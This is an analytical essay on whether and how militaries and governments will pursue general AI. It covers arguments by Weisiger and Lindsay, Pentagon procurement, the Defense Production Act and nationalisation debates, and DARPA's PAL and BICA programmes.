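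Ray Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) illustrates which uses of AI soldiers might accept. Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that compared the sources and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill in close combat, where a figure at a window may be aiming a rifle or hanging out washing. He objects to giving AI authority, so an army could respect his view and still buy the most general AI available for advice.

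Armies also accept less dependable systems in wartime. Ukrainian forces routinely use AI to recognise targets and help drones navigate. Russia has kept improving the V2U, which CSIS describes as the closest anyone has come to a fully autonomous drone. The United States has used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, although Directive 3000.09 has no specific testing rules for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

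The Pentagon has also been slow to build the oversight it promised. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported on a Government Accountability Office audit. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

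The best evidence that armed forces mainly want narrow systems is what they ask to buy. According to CSIS, the Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. That request was more than ten times DARPA's entire budget. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Both the group and the command are concerned with autonomy in JASON's more modest sense. The Pentagon may still be interested in general AI but expect companies to pay for it.

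A fair test of the control argument would give a narrow tool and a general model the same military job, then change the conditions without warning. Testers would record how often each system failed, how serious the failures were, and whether operators anticipated them. If the general model did better, dependability would become a reason to buy it. Data on how often the Pentagon waives its own reviews would also help. If it waives them regularly, it values dependability less than its rules suggest.

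### What smarter decisions would add

The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes the value argument most directly in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He asks what a country would gain from having AGI, without taking a position on whether it is near, and divides the possible gains into smarter decisions and faster ones.

Intelligence helps less against an unpredictable opponent. Suppose an army can attack through either of two mountain passes, and the defender has one reserve force that can hold whichever pass it occupies. If the defender chooses the pass by tossing a coin, the attack succeeds half the time no matter how intelligent the attacker is, because there is no pattern to discover.

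Weisiger gives the example of the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but their plan was also a huge gamble. If French and British generals had understood it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Well-prepared defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, so even the best route through them brings heavy losses. A new military AGI might also have blind spots, and enemies would look for them.

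This works as long as the AI only chooses moves within a fixed situation. Aschenbrenner's claims are about changing the situation. In the example of the two passes, let q be the chance that the attacker picks the undefended pass and w the chance of beating the reserve if the attacker meets it. The chance of success is

q + (1 − q) × w

The coin toss makes q 50 per cent, and the reserve's strength makes w zero. If AI could locate the reserve 90 per cent of the time, the attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If AI-designed weapons instead gave the attacker a 60 per cent chance against the reserve, the attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time, even with no better guessing. With both improvements, it would succeed 96 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why a lead in surveillance or weapons research could matter far more than better generalship.

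Weisiger would answer that the defender adapts, so the dispute is largely about whether the defender has time to. In Ukraine, both sides copy and counter each other at roughly human speed. If AI let one country do decades of weapons research in a few years, its rival might still be working on a defence against one weapon when the next arrived. Nobody has observed such a contest, and Weisiger's examples all come from wars between human planners, so they cannot rule it out.

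Weisiger considers cyber operations the most likely area for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin, since it might find and exploit software flaws much more effectively. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. Defenders can also air-gap critical systems (keep them physically disconnected from outside networks). But the Russian example shows the limits of human hackers and is weak evidence about a much more capable attacker. Better evidence would come from exercises in which both sides have strong AI and one side's is a year ahead. If the defenders could repair flaws as quickly as the attackers found them, that would support Weisiger's view even in the field where he is least confident.

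### What faster decisions would add

An AGI could direct a swarm of drones faster than human defenders could react, or combine data from so many sensors that an enemy could not hide. Weisiger agrees that such abilities would change warfare and widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, but he expects opponents to respond as they have in Ukraine, with jamming equipment and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and few machines survive for long under modern firepower, so the limit becomes how quickly factories can replace them. AI well below the level of AGI would also provide much of the benefit of speed.

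The factory limit may be less firm than he suggests, because a general AI could work on production too. It might design drones that are cheaper to build or find a substitute for a scarce part. It could not build a new factory overnight, so the side with more machines in stock might still win a short war.

Nuclear weapons set a firmer limit. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try to destroy another state's arsenal while weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single surviving one can do intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner disputes the part about hiding, since he expects AI to make quiet submarines detectable. Even if he is right, the attacker needs near-perfect results. If an enemy has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per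 cent each, it is still only about 90 per cent, and few leaders would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing several cities.

Politics may limit what a country gains even after a military victory. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AGI could write propaganda persuasive enough to turn people against their own core interests. People might resist harder if they suspected a message came from an enemy's AI.

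He concludes that going first would bring only a limited advantage, so states have relatively little reason to race or to work in secret. He adds that this holds only if policymakers share his view. Some military writers disagree. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Zweibelson predicts that AI beyond human ability will bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and the future of war.

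Officials can prepare for more than one of these forecasts. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, asked for plans covering a wide range of outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) mentions people losing control of AI and China getting ahead through a technological surprise. The effect on national power could therefore range from a rival's sudden gain to a disaster for everyone, including the country that built the system.

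### Lindsay's institutional argument

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues that AI works well in business because of conditions that war lacks. He breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable because they complement it. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of earlier trips and clear goals, but it still needs a driver to get through a crowded street.

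Armies have fewer of these advantages. Wars are rare, so armies get few chances to practise, and enemies hide or falsify the data. Governments often disagree about what they are fighting for. Courts and shared technical standards keep most people in business cooperating, but in war the other side is trying to wreck the system. Lindsay therefore expects armed forces to use AI mostly in orderly, bureaucratic settings, and to become more bureaucratic in order to use it. He also expects opponents to change, just as people who live in an economy that can make machine guns rarely fight with spears.

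The war in Ukraine is a partial test of Lindsay's argument. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and the war has produced an enormous amount of data. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video with satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send to chatbots. A long war with thousands of similar strikes gives AI much of the repetition that Lindsay thought it would lack. But the way people develop and use the technology is very much as he would predict. Volunteers created Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and it grew as soldiers asked for more. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people.

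Lindsay's point about data also applies more to narrow AI than to general AI. A classifier trained only on images of tanks needs new images when the enemy changes its camouflage, whereas a general system could use what it had learned elsewhere about paint, shadows and deception. If data about war is scarce, a system that needs less of it is more valuable. The part of his argument that still applies to general AI is mainly about judgement, because someone has to decide what the war is for and what risks are acceptable.

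Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that these judgements are as much a human job as they were in the Bronze Age. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, partly because computers do not care about anything and cannot make real commitments. That forecast is the weakest part of his case. A machine could plan a supply route or find a software flaw without caring about the result, and armies would pay for both. His institutional argument does not depend on the forecast, because general AI would still have to work among confused allies and hostile opponents.

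Lindsay explains more persuasively why armies fund ambitious AI they may never use. Contractors and military offices gain from exaggerating what a system will do, and few outsiders can check. Parnas said people working on missile defence had told him that the software could not be built but that the project should continue because it might fund some good research. If that attitude was common, a large military AI budget was a poor guide to what commanders wanted.

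Staff numbers would be one way to test Lindsay's view. If general AI replaces judgement and coordination, an air operations centre that now needs several hundred people should be able to run the same number of flights with far fewer, even after the enemy changes tactics. Lindsay would expect the centre to keep most of its people and move many of them to new jobs looking after the AI.

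## The case that governments will buy or direct private AI instead of building it

A government could accept the incentive argument and still decide not to build general AI itself. Armed forces buy most of their lorries and computer chips from private firms, and few generals think this makes their forces weaker. On this view, companies will build general AI because they already have the researchers, chips and money, and states will use contracts and the law to get what they want from it.

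The former US deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman thinks governments have already missed their chance to monopolise the technology. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. A state that wanted its own general AI would have to hire researchers away from the companies and compete with them for chips, or take the companies over. If it could get an equally good system by signing a contract, it would have little reason to do either.

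### Electricity or a bomb

Much of Aschenbrenner's case for a government AI project would apply equally well to electricity. Electricity spread quickly, it made the countries that had it far stronger than those that did not, and no modern army could fight without it. Yet the United States never had a Manhattan Project for it. Steel and computing have a similar history. Private firms supply most of both, and the armed forces are often not the largest customer.

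A government can usually keep a military secret without owning a whole industry. Building a B-2 bomber takes electricity and jet engines, but a rival who could buy both would still lack the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. The Pentagon can protect the last few steps of production and leave the earlier ones to the market. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the process, from the enriched uranium to the finished warhead.

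Which pattern general AI follows depends on how much people must add to a model before it is useful in war. If an air force has to connect the model to its own sensors, give it classified data and write software that turns its answers into orders, the model is one input among many, and most of the secrets are in the parts that armed forces already know how to guard. In 2024 there was some evidence that models needed such additions. GPT-4 solved only about 2 per cent of the problems in a test of real software repairs, but a system that surrounded a model with planning and coding tools solved 14 to 23 per cent. Developers have since trained much of that ability into the models, so the evidence is weaker now.

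The electricity comparison is least convincing on theft, because a spy can copy a finished model in full. If the model can design a weapon and write the software to control it, few secret final steps are left to protect. Officials would then have a strong reason to guard the model itself, although they could do that without owning it.

### How AI differs from the Manhattan Project

American officials have embraced the nuclear comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy, and wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She cites two experts who note that nothing involving nuclear weapons resembles releasing a powerful general tool for the public to use and improve. A nuclear launch kills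 people as the direct result of one decision, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, through what its users choose to do with it.

The two cases also differ in who had the knowledge. In 1942 nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb. Physicists had published the discovery of fission three years earlier, but no company had a partly developed bomb for the Army to buy. The people most likely to work out the design were in universities, and the war gave them a reason to move to New Mexico to work on it. Today the people who can train the most capable models work for companies that already sell them, so a government project would start by repeating work those companies had finished.

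Companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and the plutonium, and it alone decided how to use them.

The government also paid the full cost of the bomb. Spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, which in a $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion a year. The United States could afford that, but paying for the trillion-dollar computing cluster Aschenbrenner expects would take more than eight years at that rate. Private investors will put up very large sums because they expect very large sales. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Poneman mentions an estimate that the business opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion,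 more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year, but is rightly wary of it.

Civilian demand is probably the most important difference between AI and the atomic bomb. Businesses and households pay for AI, but the bomb had no civilian market. A government that took over an AI company would have to either run an enormous commercial business or stop serving the company's customers. If it stopped, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue, and the customers would look for another supplier, perhaps a foreign one.

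The history of nuclear reactors suggests that civilian demand can weaken state ownership even when a technology starts as a weapon. Congress gave the government a monopoly on reactors in 1946. In 1954, when commercial nuclear power stations were expected, Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence.

Secrecy is harder to judge. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the American public and most of Congress, but Soviet spies obtained its designs, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. AI would be much harder to hide because companies sell access to their models around the world, researchers change employers, and some developers publish model files for anyone to download. A late government takeover would protect only new advances, since rivals would keep what they had already learned.

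### When a state has reason to step in

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a general theory of when a technology deserves attention from the highest levels of a state. They put it as a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military value. An externality is an effect on the country that the firm or military service making the decisions does not take into account. Ding and Dafoe use "nationalization" to mean the extent to which the effect helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals. They are not referring to state ownership, so "rivalry" would be clearer.

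Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on any of them makes the result low. Infantry platoons depend on machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so a president need not worry about supply. Basic medical research has large benefits that its funders do not capture, but rival countries share them. Even nuclear weapons can score low if the state that owns them already takes all their effects into account. A technology can therefore be extremely important without giving the state any reason to do more than it already does.

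Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which firms and armed services, left to themselves, can fail the country:

- In a *cumulative* industry, early leaders become very hard to catch. Aircraft engines take so much money and experience to develop that Chinese firms still lagged behind even with state support.
- An *infrastructure* technology helps so many users that none of them will pay enough for it. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but told the air force nothing. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them and no fighters took off.
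- *Dependency* means relying on a supplier that an enemy could cut off. Britain's blockade in the First World War stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it used to make explosives.

AI has all three features, but Ding and Dafoe thought its role as infrastructure mattered most. They expected it to spread over decades, as electricity had, and doubted that private investors could capture enough of the gains. Investors have been much keener than that reasoning implied. Ding and Dafoe's warning about how armed forces adopt new technology has held up better. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon created its own standard language, Ada, but the services resisted, and the budget of the office in charge never rose above $7 million. One Pentagon executive later admitted that the department would have done better to adopt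 any existing language.

The theory is advice to governments, not a forecast of what they will do. Applied to general AI, it suggests that a state should act where a company's interests differ from the country's, and theft is probably the clearest case. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a model to a foreign spy would cost its developer $5 billion and the country $100 billion, and that $1 billion of extra security would lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The security would be worth $10 billion to the country but only $0.5 billion to the company, so the company would not buy it. The government could pay for the security or require it by law without owning the company. Ownership makes more sense if these conflicts are so common that officials would otherwise have to supervise almost every decision.

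Even limited intervention can weaken a country's own firms. American firms had about half the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe were writing. Restricting sales to China would slow Chinese chipmakers, but it would also send business to European and Japanese competitors and leave American firms with less money to stay ahead.

### From customer to owner

A government can increase its control over private AI by degrees. The legal bases below are those of the United States.

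| Form of involvement | What the government gains | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of a model, or a version made for its needs | Procurement law, including agreements to build prototypes | The company can decline or set conditions |
| Security rules | A say over who may receive chips, models or secret information | Export-control law and the rules for classified contracts | The company still decides what to build |
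| Priority order | First place in the queue | Title I of the Defense Production Act | The act is temporary and sets conditions |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and perhaps some votes | A deal with the company, with uncertain support from the Defense Production Act | A small stake brings little control |
| Nationalisation | Control over what the company builds and who may use it | Probably a new act of Congress | Owners are entitled to compensation, and staff can leave |

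Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Under Title I the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. That could put the Pentagon first in line for scarce chips or computing time. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

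It is much less clear whether a priority order could make a company train a new model or drop its limits on how customers may use an existing one. The regulations have generally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Lawyers could argue at length about whether a ban on certain military uses is one of those terms.

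The act's other two titles are less coercive. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies, which might suit the merger of AI laboratories that Aschenbrenner imagines. It also lets the president demand information from businesses, although the maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

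Critics think presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its original purpose. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes a wartime law that has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The law professor Dan Farber makes a similar point in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), joking that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act carefully.

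But the act is less secure than it is reputed to be. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Most were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a stopgap spending bill that included an extension, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap became law in early September, with funding until 11 December. The act was therefore probably still in force at the start of December, but only under a temporary extension. A House bill to renew it for five years would allow priority orders only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The responsible committee approved that bill 41 to 0.

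Equity stakes have even less support in the text of the act. In July 2025 the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, and company filings cited Title III as the authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the relevant section does not explicitly mention buying shares. The House bill would allow such purchases only if they left the government with less than 15 per cent of a company, and would require officials to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

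President Trump raised the idea of stakes in AI companies in June 2026, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, more than the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all its Defense Production Act work in fiscal year 2027. A stake that small would still give the government no obvious power to decide which models OpenAI releases. Techdirt sees such offers as a way to avoid political attack, and asks what would happen to the public's money if AI shares fell. A government that profits from an AI company may also be slower to regulate it.

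Governments can control private AI in so many ways that the prediction that they will "buy or direct" it could fit almost any outcome. A fairer test is whether officials decide what the next model is for and who may use it. If they do, the country has a government AI project, whoever owns the shares. By that test, the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is narrower than it first appears, because he does not insist on state ownership either.

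### The case against private control

The opposing case is that general AI is too dangerous or powerful to stay in private hands. Aschenbrenner argued this partly because of the power it would give a single chief executive. Gibbons shares that concern, although she is sceptical of nuclear analogies in general. Many Americans dislike that their president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons argues that the heads of AI companies are also individuals whose decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions of people.

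Contracts would do little about this, since they let the government use a model without stopping the company from selling it to others. Regulation could do more, because a law could require safety tests, or an official's approval before a release, without changing who owns the company. Supporters of nationalisation have to show that rules like these would fail.

How much a takeover could achieve may depend on its timing. If AI learns to do most office jobs before it can do AI research, and the next step requires far larger data centres, governments would see the effect on employment and might have several years to bring the largest supplies of chips under their control. But if the first system to alarm them can already do AI research, and half a dozen other developers are close behind, seizing one company might give a government only a year before its rivals had the same technology.

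On the political left, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman finds it damning that people who believe this keep building the technology. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not excuse its maker from liability for smaller harms. His broader complaint, that a company should not draft the rules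 for its own product, is harder to dismiss.

Some readers thought Ackerman wanted the state to bail the companies out. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory". The act once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article from Marine Corps University, links the end of seizures to a 1952 Supreme Court ruling. The Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

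Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require just compensation. France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalised in the 1980s, as Ackerman acknowledges. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost about 28 times the Pentagon's 2027 request for the Defense Production Act. The price might fall sharply if investors expected a takeover, but many of the researchers might leave before the takeover happened.

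Adam Thierer makes a free-market case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership, usually in the name of safety, security or jobs. Few people would want a private market in nuclear warheads, however, so this pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such demands but does not show that they are always wrong.

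The left is also divided. An essay on the progressive site Common Dreams warns against a second Manhattan Project because wartime secrecy in the first suppressed scientists' dissent, and fear of a German bomb kept them working after most of that threat had gone. Ackerman himself worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, yet nationalisation would give their technology to the government that runs that state. Voters can at least remove a president, but not a chief executive. However, if Congress added no other checks, public ownership could replace several powerful executives with a single president, who can already launch nuclear weapons alone.

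## Did DARPA turn towards general systems?

The early claim that the US government had begun to pursue general AI rested mostly on research programmes that DARPA started between 2002 and 2009. DARPA often asked for general abilities in its solicitations from those years. But it could ask for them without committing much money, so the amounts it spent and the programmes it continued are better evidence of how much it wanted them.

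### Cognitive systems and the Personalized Assistant that Learns

Brachman and Lemnios (2002) announced the cognitive systems effort in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, an article for computing researchers. DARPA solicited proposals for a new class of system that could, among other things, "reason in a variety of ways". In its yearly request to Congress for research money, it went further and promised computers that would learn from experience, take advice, cope with surprise and "know what they are doing" (*RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet*, 2005).

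The largest programme in this effort was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), which began in 2003. DARPA wanted software that would do the work of an executive assistant for a military commander or an office worker, such as sorting email, arranging meetings, tracking what people had agreed to do, and helping to prepare slides. SRI led one team, whose system was called CALO, and Carnegie Mellon led the other. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, remembers more than 400 researchers taking part. The budget heading that covered PAL received $47.8 million in fiscal year 2005 and $52.7 million in 2006, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006).

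Much of the difficulty was getting separate learning programs to help one another. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) gives the example of CALO, which had one program that assigned emails to projects and another that assigned documents. They had to be separate because an email has a list of recipients, which is a good clue to its project, and a document usually doesn't. But when a user filed an email under a project, CALO could treat the attached files as probable examples of that project's documents and use them to train the second program. If the second program later reassigned another attachment, CALO could use the change to retrain the first.

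Each year the assistants had to pass a test that measured how much they had improved after a week of learning. Brachman, Gunning and Burke recall that the tests were frustrating and sometimes counterproductive but also led to new ideas. CALO's task-learning software went into the Army's Command Post of the Future, a system for commanders and their staff, where users could teach the software routine jobs such as preparing the morning briefing. SRI also set up a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. The original plan was for businesses and users to teach Siri new procedures, but the version Apple released was more limited and, as Alspector and Dietterich note, more robust.

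PAL was general in the sense that one assistant would do many office tasks and keep learning new ones. That is much broader than an email filter, but still far from an assistant that could also do the work of an unrelated profession.

### Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures

DARPA came closer to asking for general AI in 2005, with its Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme. In the solicitation, quoted in a mailing-list exchange involving Goertzel (2005), DARPA complained that AI research had fallen short of "integrated, versatile, intelligent systems". It proposed to try again using psychology and neuroscience. Teams would first produce designs, and in a later phase build models that could eventually "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations".

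In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?*, the agency said that engineers could write specialised software for almost any well-defined problem, but that their systems "still lack the general, flexible learning abilities of human cognition". This is nearly the same as the modern distinction between narrow and general AI.

David Gunning, who managed the programme, told Neurology Reviews that BICA's goal was "not to create general computer systems that think like humans" (*Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*). He wanted software that was very good at particular applications and could apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The scientists he funded hoped for more, and Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado thought the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything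 that people do.

These statements differ partly because the solicitation described an ultimate goal, while Gunning was talking about what researchers could manage in five years. He thought a computer with full human intelligence was very far off. Still, quoting only the solicitation would overstate what DARPA was planning to build.

The design phase began in October 2005 and funded eight teams from universities such as MIT, Michigan and Carnegie Mellon and companies such as Numenta. The teams had little in common beyond an interest in the mind. O'Reilly's group was joining models of three brain regions, which handled recognising objects, remembering episodes and controlling behaviour. O'Reilly's vision model could already recognise 100 everyday objects at different angles and sizes. The University of Maryland team wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities that would start with little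 knowledge and learn in a simple environment. John Laird of Michigan hoped to study how emotions affect decisions.

### One architecture, step by step

George Mason University's design illustrates what these teams meant by an architecture. *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (De Jong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008) describes the design as having three kinds of component.

A *schema* is a template for an object, an event or a rule, such as "yield to the car on the right". Because every schema has the same format, the system could in principle make new ones from spoken instructions. To teach a robot what "to the right of the pillar" means, an instructor might tell it to face the pillar, memorise the distance, turn right until the pillar is no longer straight ahead, and then find the spot that far in front of itself. The robot would store the procedure and use it for any other object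 in place of the pillar.

A *mental state* is a set of filled-in schemas that belong to one person at one time. "I-Now" holds what the agent currently perceives and intends, "I-Next" holds what it expects, and "Boss-Now" holds what it thinks its boss believes and wants.

A *cognitive map* stores related ideas close together. The team built one automatically from dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, and found that its main direction ran from bad to good.

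The designers illustrated all this with a short conversation. The agent has just driven its boss around a virtual city. The boss gets out, says that he will take a train, and tells the agent to go home and remember to fill the tank. The agent would respond as follows:

1. It places what it has heard in I-Now, recognises the speaker and creates Boss-Now to hold the boss's wishes.
2. It simulates what the boss will do next and works out that he has to get to the station.
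3. Its built-in goal is to make the boss happy, so it considers going home, filling the tank and offering him a lift. Nobody has asked for the lift.
4. It imagines each action. Filling the tank has no location yet, but the cognitive map connects it with a pump, and the pump with a petrol station. The agent saw only one station on the tour, so it now knows where to go.
5. It arranges the imagined actions into a plan and offers the lift. I-Next supplies the new I-Now, and older states move into long-term memory.
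6. The boss says he would rather walk. The agent drops that part of the plan and says goodbye.

This is a sensible account of what a helpful assistant has to do, and the third step shows why the designers cared about modelling other minds. But the first step depends on the agent already understanding ordinary speech, which was one of the hardest problems in AI at the time. The George Mason team left vision and low-level control to other groups and expected no significant problems in connecting the parts, even though this had already gone badly in the Pilot's Associate.

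The team wrote prototypes of the core components and recorded them running in test scenarios. This shows that programmers could implement the basic operations, but it is much weaker evidence for the report's claim to have produced a "robust cognitive system capable of significant cognitive growth".

### How DARPA meant to test BICA

A general system is hard to test because its builders can prepare it for any task they know about in advance. Shane Mueller, a psychologist at Klein Associates, worked on this problem for BICA and described his work in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008). He chose the abilities of a typical two-year-old as the target because an adult expert would have been too hard to match, and a toddler can already do a wide range of things, such as name pictures, find hidden toys, climb stairs and copy what an adult does with a tool.

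The main set of tests, the Cognitive Decathlon, contained about 20 tasks in six groups, covering vision, search, control of the hands, memory, language and simple movement. At first a system only had to complete the tasks. Later it would have to reproduce human patterns of performance, including some of the mistakes. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of places. People usually find a route about 5 per cent longer than the shortest one, and the time they take rises roughly in line with the number of places. A program that searched every possible route would find a better one but would not match human performance.

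Mueller planned two further kinds of test. Longer challenges would combine many skills, so that a team could not pass with a collection of special-purpose programs. Other assessments would check whether the software's methods resembled the brain's or were ordinary AI methods named after parts of the brain.

The George Mason team also wanted to look inside the systems, to catch any that had memorised ready-made solutions. One of its proposed tests checks for an understanding of other minds without requiring good eyesight. A player tries to leave a maze by one of two exits while a guard behind a glass wall moves left or right at the same moment. The player can escape by outwitting the guard. In some rounds, though, the guard is actually the player's own reflection, which copies every move and so cannot be tricked, but does not block the exit. Most of the undergraduates who tried the game worked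 this out in 10 to 20 rounds.

These tests would have been a reasonable start on measuring generality, but DARPA ended the BICA programme before anyone had built a system to take the decathlon. Mueller (2010) later described the cancellation as sad and perhaps inevitable, and published many of the tasks as software for psychology experiments.

### Why the building phase did not follow

DARPA never properly explained why it didn't go ahead with the second phase. Coughlin (2007) broke the news in the Newark *Star-Ledger*, in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*. The agency had set aside about $9.5 million for the designs, and the next phase would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. Gunning confirmed by email that DARPA had decided against it. A spokeswoman mentioned "changing priorities" and said the agency reviewed its programmes every 18 months, considering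 available money and technical progress. Researchers had been hearing rumours since late 2006, but DARPA's website was still inviting proposals in March 2007, which may be why Route Fifty described the second phase as under way.

Money was part of the reason DARPA dropped BICA, its artificial brain project. Congress cut $35 million from the cognitive computing project, which included BICA, for fiscal year 2006, but DARPA still planned to develop the decathlon when it wrote its 2007 request after that cut. BICA's second phase would have cost $10 million to $20 million a year, and DARPA requested $63 million in 2007 for the budget heading that covered PAL. It could have paid for BICA by shrinking the assistant programme, but it chose to keep the assistant, which commanders could use.

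Some observers blamed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which they thought had pushed DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, towards quicker results. A budget analyst told Coughlin that he had seen no convincing data for such a shift. The difficulty of measuring progress is a more plausible cause. O'Reilly admitted that it would have been hard to tell whether the software was really adapting to new situations. One idea was to train it on one video game and test it on another. DARPA reviews its programmes for technical progress, and it would have had little evidence to judge this one by for several years.

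DARPA also cancelled a companion project, Architectures for Cognitive Information Processing, which was to design computer hardware suited to reasoning and learning. Its budget was $14 million in 2006. Funding for the wider "foundations" project that had contained it fell to $13.9 million in 2007 and to zero in 2009, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008).

### What AGI researchers made of it

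Some advocates of general AI doubted that DARPA was seriously pursuing it. In August 2005 a member of a mailing list for AI researchers wrote that he and Peter Voss, who was trying to build general AI commercially, had recently agreed that there was "very little AGI in sight" at the agency. He had since come across the BICA solicitation, which he thought looked interesting.

Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente had applied for BICA funding, replied that DARPA had rejected the application without giving a reason. He had won government contracts before, but for narrow work such as language processing. He thought money for anything resembling general AI was so scarce that every announcement attracted many applicants, and that overworked reviewers then favoured people with connections. A civilian agency had also just rejected his funding bid, despite near-maximum scores from its reviewers.

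He was a disappointed applicant, which makes his remarks about politics somewhat less reliable. He also conceded that most work on general AI was not very good, which may be another reason for DARPA's caution. But his account of the contracts he had won is useful evidence that a researcher known for wanting to build general AI found it easier to get government money for something else.

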